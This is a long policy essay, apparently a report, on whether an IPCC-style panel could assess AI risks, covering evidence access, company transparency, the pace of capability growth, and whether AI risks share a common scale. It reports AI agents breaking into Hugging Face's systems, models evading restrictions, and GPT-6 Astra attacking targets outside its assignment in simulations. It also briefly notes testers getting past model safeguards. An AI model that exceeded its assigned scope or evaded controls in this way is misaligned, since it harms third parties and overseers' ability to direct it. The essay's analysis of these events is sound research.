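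They showed that known models fall short, but did not prove that a manageable one is impossible. Their hypothesis also concerns unlimited pursuit of a goal, which may never occur in practice. They acknowledged that researchers might divide the question into parts and study each with a simpler model, and that a model too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments.

Most of what the IPCC reports would not meet a standard of proof either. Climate scientists run simulations and compare them with measurements and with ancient climates. AI researchers can do some of this for individual steps in the argument that AI could cause extinction, for example by testing whether models evade restrictions, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But they have no past case, comparable to an ancient climate, in which the whole process ran to its end. A panel could therefore report evidence about particular steps,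 but it would have little basis for estimating the overall probability of extinction.

### Whether assessment needs a theory

Supporters of a panel can reply that people often predict things they cannot explain. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI capability, and the best score has risen steadily for long periods. For forecasts a year or so ahead, extending this trend may work as well as any available method. But Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated progress, and nothing in that trend indicated the change was coming. The index also measures only test scores, so it does not help predict abilities or harm from those scores.

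Another reply is that critics compare the weakest part of AI research with the strongest part of climate research. Working Group I covers the calculation of warming from carbon dioxide. Working Groups II and III, which study impacts and ways to limit warming, have to make assumptions about future populations, prices and policies. In 2022 Working Group II declined to give a range for the total economic damage from warming because the estimates varied so widely and came from methods that could not be compared. Climate assessment therefore has much the same difficulty as AI assessment in estimating total harm, and governments still use it.

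This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a panel must predict harm precisely. However, the IPCC's work on impacts uses a common scale, which AI research lacks. Studies from many fields can describe what happens at 2 degrees of warming, whether to crops or coral reefs. A panel on AI would need a similar scale, so that experts on biology, employment and computer security could all describe the effects of the same level of capability. Time horizons are a candidate, but the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that they are not yet reliable enough.

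Supporters get more help from the history of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put it between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013, after decades of research and with far better computers. It did not narrow the likely range, to between 2.5 and 4 degrees, until 2021. Governments had agreed to the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement by then, so they evidently did not need a precise figure before they could act.

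Climate scientists did know the direction of the change and roughly how large it would be. Even the low end of the old range meant substantial warming. For AI, it is sometimes uncertain whether there is any effect at all, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where the plausible range included a small reduction in novices' success. A panel can still tell governments useful things, such as which experiments would settle the matter, but governments then have less reason to accept costly measures than they did with the climate range.

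### Forecasts that people act on

Better theory would not remove the uncertainty that comes from people's decisions, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit and which AI models to build. They can also change these plans when they hear a forecast.

The IPCC deals with this by making its projections conditional. It sets out several emissions scenarios, without saying how probable each one is, and calculates the warming that would follow from each. Across the five main scenarios in the Sixth Assessment, its best estimates for the end of the century run from 1.4 to 4.4 degrees above the late nineteenth century. If a government cuts emissions after reading the higher figure, it moves the world towards a different scenario and does not prove the IPCC wrong. Scenarios can still mislead, as Pielke complained when researchers presented very high emissions as "business as usual".

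An AI panel could write conditional forecasts too, describing, for example, what would follow if developers used ten times as much computing power and released the resulting models without new safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework already works partly this way because it sets capability thresholds. METR's judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol was below one of them bears on how OpenAI should handle the model.

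Two differences make the method weaker for AI. First, emitters usually respond slowly because power stations last for decades, and carbon dioxide stays in the air for much longer. AI developers can delay a release or change a safeguard within weeks, and attackers and defenders adjust their tactics from month to month, so an AI scenario may be out of date soon after a panel publishes it. Second, once the IPCC has fixed the emissions in a scenario, it can calculate most of the rest from physics. Fixing the computing power in an AI scenario gives a good estimate of the model's loss and perhaps some of its test scores, but the panel would still have to use judgment to estimate the model's abilities and the harm it might cause.

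This also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Hausfather and colleagues could separate errors in climate models from errors about future emissions, but that would be difficult for AI. Suppose an AI panel warned of a wave of computer attacks and none came. The panel might have overestimated the AI models, or companies might have improved their defences because of the warning. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends that modellers list every assumption, such as how often attackers try a particular method, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. Reviewers could then at least check which assumptions had failed.

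## Whether outside scientists can see the evidence

Reviewers can check a forecast's assumptions only if they can see the evidence behind them. Climate scientists usually can, because most of their evidence is public, but AI researchers often have to rely on what companies choose to publish. Critics therefore fear that an AI panel could do little more than summarise the companies' accounts.

### The public record behind climate assessment

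The best-known climate record comes from an observatory on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Charles David Keeling, a chemist, began measuring carbon dioxide there in March 1958, when the concentration was about 315 parts per million. It has since passed 420. The US government's atmospheric agency has run its own instruments at the site since 1974, and anyone can download both sets of measurements and check one against the other.

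Several groups estimate global temperature from the records of thousands of weather stations. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the existing estimates, set up Berkeley Earth to make a new one. His team found nearly the same warming as the other groups had, and in 2012 he announced that he had changed his mind.

Access to the data has also let rivals find mistakes. A satellite record compiled at the University of Alabama in Huntsville long showed less warming in the lower atmosphere than other evidence suggested. In 2005 Carl Mears and Frank Wentz, using data from the same satellites, traced part of the gap to an error in how the Alabama team corrected for the time of day, and the team then fixed it.

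Even the output of climate models is public. Since 1995 modelling groups around the world have run the same experiments, such as raising carbon dioxide by 1 per cent a year. They now put the results in a shared archive, where scientists who have never built a climate model can compare them.

Some of this openness came only after pressure. The Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia refused requests for the station data behind its temperature record, partly because some national weather services had supplied data in confidence. After hackers released the unit's emails in 2009, critics accused it of hiding evidence. An inquiry team found it could download similar data from public sources and produce its own temperature series within two days. The unit released nearly all its station data in 2011. Pressure might also make AI companies more open, but the inquiry could check the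 unit's work before 2011 only because others held much of the same data.

### What Exxon knew

Oil companies had private climate research, but it gave them little knowledge that outsiders lacked. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's scientists. It found 16 temperature projections, the earliest from 1977, and compared them with later warming using the methods that Hausfather and colleagues had applied to academic projections.

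Between 63 and 83 per cent of Exxon's projections were accurate by these tests. They averaged 0.20 degrees of warming a decade, give or take 0.04, which matched academic and government projections within the margin of error. The company publicly emphasised doubts that its own scientists' work contradicted.

University and government scientists had published projections of global warming as good as Exxon's, so governments did not need the company's files to learn how much the planet would warm. The internal memos that journalists uncovered in 2015 changed what people knew about Exxon but added little to climate science.

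The two groups partly overlapped. Exxon's scientists typically developed their models with independent researchers, and four of the 16 projections came from models built outside the company. Supran and colleagues also disclose that two of them have advised on lawsuits against oil companies. But neither point weakens the case that outsiders could reach the same results.

An AI company could withhold evidence more easily than Exxon could, because it makes the models that scientists want to study. Few outsiders could afford to train a comparable model, and one they trained might behave differently. If a company privately found that an unreleased model was dangerous and publicly denied it, outside scientists would have no equivalent of Keeling's measurements to contradict it.

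### What an AI assessor needs

Academic researchers regularly compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much AI companies disclose. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about each one's main model as of May 2025, giving a point for each question on which the company had disclosed enough. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024.

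That fall probably exaggerates the change. Fifty-five of the questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers added companies that disclosed very little, such as xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Only seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, half as many as the year before.

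For an assessor, the gaps matter more than the average:

| Evidence | Who holds it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing power used in training** | The developer and sometimes its cloud provider | Exact figures from two of the 13 companies |
| **Test results** | The developer and any outside testers | Capability scores from 12 companies, but only two let others reproduce them |
| **Usage** | The developer and businesses that build on its model | No detailed figures on the amount of use |
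| **Incidents** | The developer and the people affected | Cases that someone reports |
| **AI's share of AI research** | The developer | Figures that the developer chooses to release |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used in the final training run. Wan and colleagues note that companies were least open about the models that outsiders believe used the most computing power. Without these figures, a panel cannot reliably apply scaling laws. Outside groups such as Epoch AI publish estimates, but a panel could not check them against the companies' records.

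Companies publish many test scores, but none of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. If the training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability. Companies published less about risks, and only four both tested for them before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability scores help sell a model, while evidence of risk could help someone sue its developer.

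To study AI's effects on jobs or fraud, a panel needs usage data showing who relies on AI and for what. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations with its Claude models, but this covers only one company's customers. Sometimes the developer lacks the data too. IBM and Writer said they lacked information about how businesses used their models.

Public incident counts are hard to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the number of cases in the AI Incident Database rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The OECD's separate count reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. A panel could use either count to describe kinds of harm, but not to estimate how often harm occurs, because a rising count may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporting. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that databases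 of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part in an attack.

Companies have the most control over evidence about AI's role in developing better AI. This evidence bears on how fast future models might improve. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It noted that its own models made the ratings. OpenAI has also relied on its own measurements to judge whether it has built an automated research assistant. Both companies' results may be right, but outsiders cannot recalculate them from public data.

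### An incident in July 2026

Developers, governments and the public can learn about an incident at very different times, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. By OpenAI's account, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood then published detailed reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI's discovery. Formal questions from the Senate began in the second week of September, when US senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, but some officials may have known much more before then.

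A five-week delay would hardly matter to a panel that reports once a year. The greater problem is that if agents misbehave only inside their developer's own systems, there may be no outsider able to report it. In this incident, the victim was able to detect the misbehavior and willing to disclose it.

### Evidence without peer review

Much of the latest AI research has not passed peer review, so the Safety Report's writers needed another way to filter out poor work. According to Pouget and colleagues, the interim edition of May 2024 used only published sources that its writers considered "high-quality". They looked for signs such as a clear account of the methods, an honest discussion of their limits, and influence among scientists. A company's report on its own model could meet all these standards. The writers had no arrangement for using confidential data, so they could not check a company's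 published claims against its internal records.

The IPCC has also had trouble with grey literature. In 2007 it warned that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Glaciologists knew from their own work that such thick ice could not melt so quickly, and the IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010. If a company makes a similar error in a document about an unreleased AI model, outsiders may have no measurements to check it against.

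Developers also have a conflict of interest when they supply the evidence. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried that companies would publicise their successes and leave out their failures. They also complained that companies had no standard format for reporting evaluations, which makes omissions harder to spot. However, a panel cannot assume that companies understate danger, because warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its power.

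A panel could deal with part of this problem by stating who ran each test, who paid for it and whether anyone else had repeated it. The IPCC's scales could then help, provided that authors counted company reports based on the same internal test as one line of evidence, however well the reports agreed. Mastrandrea and colleagues described evidence as most robust when it comes from several consistent and independent lines.

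### Ways for outsiders to see more

Supporters of a panel reply that outsiders can already test released models. METR and many university researchers do this, so a panel need not rely entirely on what developers report. But most developers keep the model on their own computers, and users can only send it requests. The developer can change the model at any time, so a researcher who repeats a test may unknowingly be testing a different model. Six of the 13 companies in the transparency index did not explain how they handled new versions.

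Outside scientists may also have the least access to the models that pose the greatest risk. In November 2026 OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). This may be a sensible precaution, but it means fewer people can check the company's claims. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

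Open-weight models avoid some of these problems. Their developers publish the parameters, so researchers can run a fixed copy, remove its safeguards and examine its inner workings. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the same lag applies to the length of tasks AI agents can complete, which the UN panel says doubles every four to seven months, this implies that open models could complete tasks half to two-thirds as long as the best closed models can.

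This makes open models a good guide to what closed models could recently do, but a poorer guide to how a particular closed model behaves, since its developer may have used different training data and safeguards. Publishing a model's parameters also does not reveal how the developer made it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released open-weight models, yet Wan and colleagues placed all three in the bottom half of their index.

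Government institutes can sometimes test closed models before release and with safeguards switched off. Britain's AI Security Institute did both with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Users of the public version could not have obtained this result, because that version refuses advanced requests of this kind. The institute reported the result on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. No British law requires developers to hand over models for testing, so the institute depends on their cooperation.

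The European Union has legal powers that the institute lacks. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU and evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers who refuse. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists, who can ask the Commission to demand information they need for their work. No other arrangement comes as close to giving a scientific panel the power to obtain company data.

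Even so, much of what the Commission learns will stay confidential, because the Act protects trade secrets. Wan and colleagues write that the Act requires little public disclosure from developers. An international panel would therefore need the Commission to publish summaries or agree to share data. Even then, developers could keep a model out of Europe.

The UN panel has no comparable powers and does no research of its own. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who co-wrote the UN University brief, suggests that national bodies could assess AI risks and report to the panel. Countries already report this way on epidemics and nuclear safety. She warns that national reports can be late, incomplete or hard to compare. For frontier models, the most important reports would have to come from the few countries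 where the leading developers are based. One of these, the United States, voted against appointing the panel's members.

Some developers have offered access voluntarily. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such evaluators could see unreleased models and check how much of the research AI does. They would be most useful to a panel if they could publish unwelcome findings without needing the company's permission or risking dismissal.

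Earlier promises give some reason for caution. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models' parameters from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing to show they were keeping that commitment. Some companies disclosed new information in response to the transparency index's questions on the same subject, and eight of the 13 in its sample now describe their security measures. Companies seem more willing to account for a promise when someone asks and publishes the answer.

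Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries, through which companies could share data that they will not publish. Aviation has had such an intermediary since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days.

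Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. There are many thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description of an incident could easily reveal which company was involved. An intermediary could combine several cases before publishing, but the published account would then lack details that scientists need. Voluntary reports also cannot give reliable incident rates in either field, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. A panel could learn from the reports what has gone wrong, and other developers could perhaps use them in time to prevent a repeat, but the panel would need another way to find out how common the problem was.

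## Whether reports can keep pace with the technology

Even if companies opened their records to a panel, its findings could be out of date by the time governments read them. An IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who run the Safety Report, wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that even one report a year could not capture the pace of change.

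### How quickly a finding ages

Climate scientists can work slowly because the main quantity they track changes slowly. The world is warming by roughly 0.2 degrees a decade, or about 0.12 degrees in six years. For its 2021 report, Working Group I stopped accepting new papers at the end of January and published in August, by which time the world had warmed by about another hundredth of a degree.

The usual comparison for AI is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Estimates of its doubling time range from about three months to seven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used seven months. A chart in the UN panel's preliminary report gives 6.6 months for the earlier data and 4.6 months since October 2024 (United Nations). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days since 2024 but more than six months for the whole period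 since 2019, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting date.

The doubling time determines how far a report falls behind:

**Growth = 2 ^ (months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)**

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| **4 months** | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| **7 months** | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 5.9 times |

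Suppose a panel stops collecting evidence when the best model has a time horizon of two hours, and publishes six months later. With a four-month doubling time, the best model could manage tasks of about 5.7 hours by publication and about 45 hours by the next annual edition. With a seven-month doubling time, the figures would be 3.6 and 12 hours. In both cases more of the error builds up after publication than before it, so publishing more often would help more than writing faster.

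Over a six-year cycle, task length would grow about 1,250 times on the seven-month trend and about 260,000 times on the four-month trend. The second figure would turn a two-hour task into one that takes a person more than 200 working years. This shows why nobody could use the trend to plan a report due six years later, though the figure should not be treated as a forecast.

The time horizon also covers a narrow kind of work, because the researchers who devised it used 170 tasks in software and research. According to Bengio and colleagues, these tasks leave out much that makes real projects difficult, such as incomplete information and coordination with others. Success also falls quickly as tasks get longer. Models that completed half of the 2.5-hour tasks completed fewer than a quarter of the four-hour ones. An eightfold rise in the time horizon therefore does not make a model eight times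 as useful.

The trend is also not certain to continue. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and a single training run already costs about $500 million. If investors stop paying for that growth, progress could slow.

### Three statements from February 2026

The Safety Report's second edition is a good test because its writers worked quickly. It used evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). By early October, at least three of its statements about what AI could do needed revising or qualifying.

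The writers reported that the best systems succeeded half the time on programming tasks lasting just over two hours. Five days before publication, METR had put the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. By May it had put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks could reliably measure. Part of the increase came from a change in METR's task set, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. But even on the new tasks, the highest figure more than quadrupled between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and METR's evaluation of Mythos in March 2026.

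Bengio and colleagues also projected that AI systems could complete tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the time horizon at 80 per cent success, then about 30 minutes, kept doubling every seven months. Reaching three eight-hour days would take about 5.6 doublings, which is a little over three years at that rate, or less than two years if the time horizon doubled every four months.

In the second statement, the Safety Report said most experts agreed that AI could not solve mathematical and scientific problems requiring novel insight. It cited a forecast for FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Experts gave even odds that AI would solve 55 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75 per cent by 2030. By July 2026 the best score on the three lower tiers was 88 per cent, according to the UN panel's preliminary report (United Nations). In September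 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared that tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. The February statement now looks out of date for mathematics, though it may still hold for the sciences.

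The third statement matters most to governments. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When the UN panel presented its brief on the incident in September, Bengio said that loss of control required a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

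This does not plainly contradict the February statement, because people did stop the attack. The UN panel also defined losing control more broadly, as any case where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. But a minister who had read only the February report would have had reason to think the danger was more remote than Bengio now thought.

A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, shows even more clearly how much AI performance can change in six months. An AI model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, it put the best AI score at 0.50 per cent. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the set-up that the foundation uses to compare models. A panel that stopped collecting evidence in March and published in September would have told governments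 that AI failed this test almost completely.

Such jumps can exaggerate overall progress. Designers of new tests look for tasks that current models cannot do, so scores start near zero and have a long way to rise. Scores also depend on the set-up. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

Safeguards can also improve quickly, so an old report may overstate danger. In February 2026 Stephen Clare, one of the Safety Report's two lead writers, said that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute had needed only minutes to get around a model's safeguards at the start of 2025, but seven to ten hours with the latest models (Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026).

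Other statements stayed accurate for longer. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI performed worse in languages with little text online, and in July the UN panel found that this gap was not narrowing.

### The evidence dilemma

Keeping up with test scores is easier than finding out how AI affects people. AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit themselves to rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel has adopted the term. It warned in a press release that clear evidence might come too late for governments to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

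The evidence is slow to appear because people have to start using a model and its effects have to build up before researchers can collect data and rule out other causes. In early 2025, for example, METR ran a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent on complex tasks, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The Safety Report cited this result a year later, when programmers were already using better tools.

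Research on jobs has the same difficulty. The UN panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It also cites Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, the panel could not say which finding was the better guide to other countries.

Publishing faster would not solve this problem, because it shortens only the last step. A monthly report could include current test scores and still contain little evidence about employment. The UN panel suggests tracking AI systems continuously after release, using incident reports and anonymised data on how people use them. This could provide evidence of harm sooner, though companies would have to supply much of the data.

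Governments can also prepare before the evidence arrives. In a foreword to the February report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, pointed to "if-then" commitments, in which a developer or government decides in advance what it will do if a model passes a certain threshold, though such commitments still need tests that models cannot cheat.

Another method is to plan for several futures at once. The OECD prepared four scenarios for the Safety Report and considered all of them plausible. By 2030, progress could stall, slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. That range is too wide to guide a budget, but a safeguard that makes sense in all four scenarios does not need rethinking each time a company releases a model.

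### Faster publications

The Safety Report's team responded to the pace of AI by publishing shorter reports, called Key Updates, on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management.

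The October update gave readers information they would otherwise have waited until February to get. The time horizon at 50 per cent success had risen about sevenfold in a year, from 18 minutes to over two hours. A reader who knew only the seven-month doubling time would have expected a 3.3-fold increase. At 80 per cent success, however, the time horizon rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour, which is closer to the seven-month trend.

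An update can also cover a single event. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack about ten weeks after it happened, and less than a month after OpenAI, METR and Redwood released their detailed accounts.

Critics who compare AI's pace with that of the IPCC's main reports often leave out climate science's faster publications. The special reports that the IPCC writes between its main reports are only moderately fast. In April 2016 it agreed to write the report on 1.5 degrees of warming, which it published in October 2018.

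Scientists outside the formal IPCC process work faster. Piers Forster, who helped lead the IPCC's chapter on climate sensitivity, has published *Indicators of Global Climate Change* with dozens of colleagues every year since 2023. They recalculate important IPCC figures using methods close to the IPCC's own. The 2025 edition put the current rate of warming caused by people at 0.27°C a decade.

They also showed that some climate figures become outdated within a single cycle. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that people could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees. The 2025 edition put the remaining amount at 130 billion tonnes from the start of that year. Emissions of about 40 billion tonnes a year account for just over half of the drop, and revised estimates account for the rest. A government that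 relied on the 2021 figure until the IPCC's next main volumes in 2028 would be using a number several times too high.

Forster and his colleagues could update these numbers quickly because the IPCC had already assessed the methods. AI researchers have no equivalent set of assessed methods. METR and Epoch AI publish new results often, but they have to change their tests when models become too capable for them or when they find mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems. Under a two-track model, the slow report could assess which measures are reliable and the fast one could supply the latest values. The slow report would still have to revisit its choice of measures whenever models became too capable for a test.

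### Why use changes more slowly than ability

A panel may have more time than the time horizons suggest, because companies take a while to adopt what AI can do. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to US Census Bureau figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). A time horizon that doubles every four months would quadruple over the same period.

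Bengio and colleagues give reasons why the use of AI lags behind its abilities. Smaller firms often lack technical staff and the money to connect AI to their existing systems. In healthcare, AI that matches doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training. The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* relies on this gap.

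However, the Census figure misses some rapid changes. A firm counts the same whether one employee uses AI to edit emails or the whole firm depends on it. Individuals have also adopted AI much faster than firms. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and by the UN panel's count more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week.

Slow adoption gives a panel time to study wages and productivity, which depend on what many firms do. The panel has much less time to study computer attacks, because one capable group can cause serious damage with a new model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included a model that OpenAI had not yet released, so the harm did not depend on adoption outside the company.

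### Findings that last

Some findings remain useful through many generations of models, particularly those about how the technology works. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that researchers could not explain in terms people can understand how general-purpose AI reaches its outputs. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still described models' inner workings as poorly understood.

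The UN panel gives another example when it explains why language models make false statements so fluently. During training, a model learns ways to turn one sentence into another, such as by replacing a name. The new sentence is usually still grammatical, but it may no longer be true. A hospital can use this explanation when deciding which tasks need checking, even without knowing the latest model's error rate.

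A report's explanation of why AI is improving can also become outdated. Until 2024 most progress came from training larger models on more data. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that many of the biggest recent gains had come from further training after this initial training. A government that judged a model's abilities only by its size would have missed these gains.

### What speed costs

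Fast reports leave less time for review. Bengio and colleagues name 71 informal reviewers of the February edition, along with 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations, and thank five people for comments on the October update. Governments' nominees and the senior advisers were involved in both, so those five were not the only people to scrutinise the update. Still, far fewer outsiders appear to have seen it before publication than saw the February edition.

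The UN panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks, and the report contains small signs of haste. In the summary, the panel writes that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on economics, the figure is roughly 60 per cent, the baseline is 1940, and the claim applies only to the United States (United Nations). Another round of review might have caught these discrepancies, though the IPCC's much longer process missed its error about Himalayan glaciers.

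Reviewers cannot catch flaws in the evidence that are discovered only after a report is published. The October update used scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, as evidence of rapid progress, but warned that models might have memorised some of the answers. Four months later, OpenAI said the test had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The company had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A slower report might have left these scores out, but it would also have delayed the findings that held up.

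Short deadlines may also exclude experts who work in a second language or have no research staff, because they will find it harder to comment within days than within the eight weeks that the IPCC allows. The UN panel already finds that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings. If its authors have only a few weeks to gather evidence, they will probably rely even more on studies from these settings, where researchers and companies publish most.

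A short review period matters less for a test score, which outsiders can often check by rerunning the test, than for a judgment about jobs or schools in countries whose researchers had no time to reply. A panel could therefore publish new scores within weeks but allow months of review for its findings about AI's effects on society, since research on those effects is slow anyway.

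## Whether AI risks are one subject or many

A panel can set different timetables for test scores and for findings about jobs because the two depend on different evidence. Some critics of an IPCC for AI think nearly all AI risks differ from one another in this way. A hiring program that favours men, an attack on a hospital's computers and a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager have little in common except the label AI. On this view, a panel on AI risks would make little sense, just as a panel on the risks of electricity would.

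### One cause and two scales

Climate scientists can study floods, failed harvests and dying coral together because greenhouse gases contribute to all of them. They can also compare the gases on a common scale, carbon dioxide equivalent. To convert a gas to this scale, they multiply its weight by the heat it traps over a chosen period relative to the same weight of carbon dioxide. Over a century, a tonne of methane traps as much heat as 27 to 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a government can compare emissions from its cattle with those from its power stations.

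The other scale is global average temperature, which studies of climate impacts in many fields share. Every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C, regardless of where people emit it or what activity produces it.

These scales involve some judgment. Over 20 years instead of 100, a tonne of methane counts as about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the choice of period affects how urgent it seems to cut emissions from cattle. The scales also measure the cause of climate change rather than the harm, which the IPCC has never convincingly added up.

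AI researchers have no agreed scale for either:

| Risk | How the harm comes about | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Bias in hiring** | Software learns from records of past discrimination | Gap between groups in the share of applicants selected |
| **Job loss** | Employers replace staff or stop recruiting | Employment and wages in exposed occupations |
| **Cyberattack** | Criminals or AI agents exploit flaws in software | Share of attacks that succeed |
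| **Biological misuse** | Someone follows a model's advice to make a pathogen | Novices' success at laboratory tasks |
| **Persuasion** | Someone tunes a model to change people's minds | Shift in opinion, in percentage points |
| **Loss of control** | A model acts on a goal that nobody intended | How often models break instructions in tests |

Experts describe the causes of AI risks in different terms. *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), a database compiled from earlier lists of AI risks, classifies each entry by who or what causes the harm. In those lists, about half of the risks are attributed to AI systems and about a third to people. An assessor looking for a common cause would first have to decide whether to study AI systems or the people who make them.

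*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) tries to make the worst risks comparable. It describes each one along the same dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and how far it spreads, and maps the steps from hazard to harm. This could help a panel find safeguards that work against several risks. But the dimensions classify risks and do not measure their size, so a panel could not use them to tell whether total risk had risen or fallen.

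### What a panel has to do without

Global temperature gives the IPCC a common scale, so governments could write limits of 1.5 and 2 degrees into the Paris Agreement and later check them against the temperature record. The UN's AI panel has no comparable measure, so when Guterres told governments "do not wait", he had no single target to offer them. When the panel launched its preliminary report, UN News' *‘The science is here’* summarised the dangers in six separate warnings, from agents that violate instructions to amateurs who use AI for fraud.

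A headline number helps get attention, but governments can regulate without one. A joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies has assessed the safety of food additives since 1956, and it later began assessing contaminants such as lead. The risks from these substances have no common cause, and the committee sets a separate safe intake for each substance where it can. Food regulators around the world use the results, although nobody adds them together. An AI panel could work the same way, provided governments did not expect it to tell them how dangerous AI is overall.

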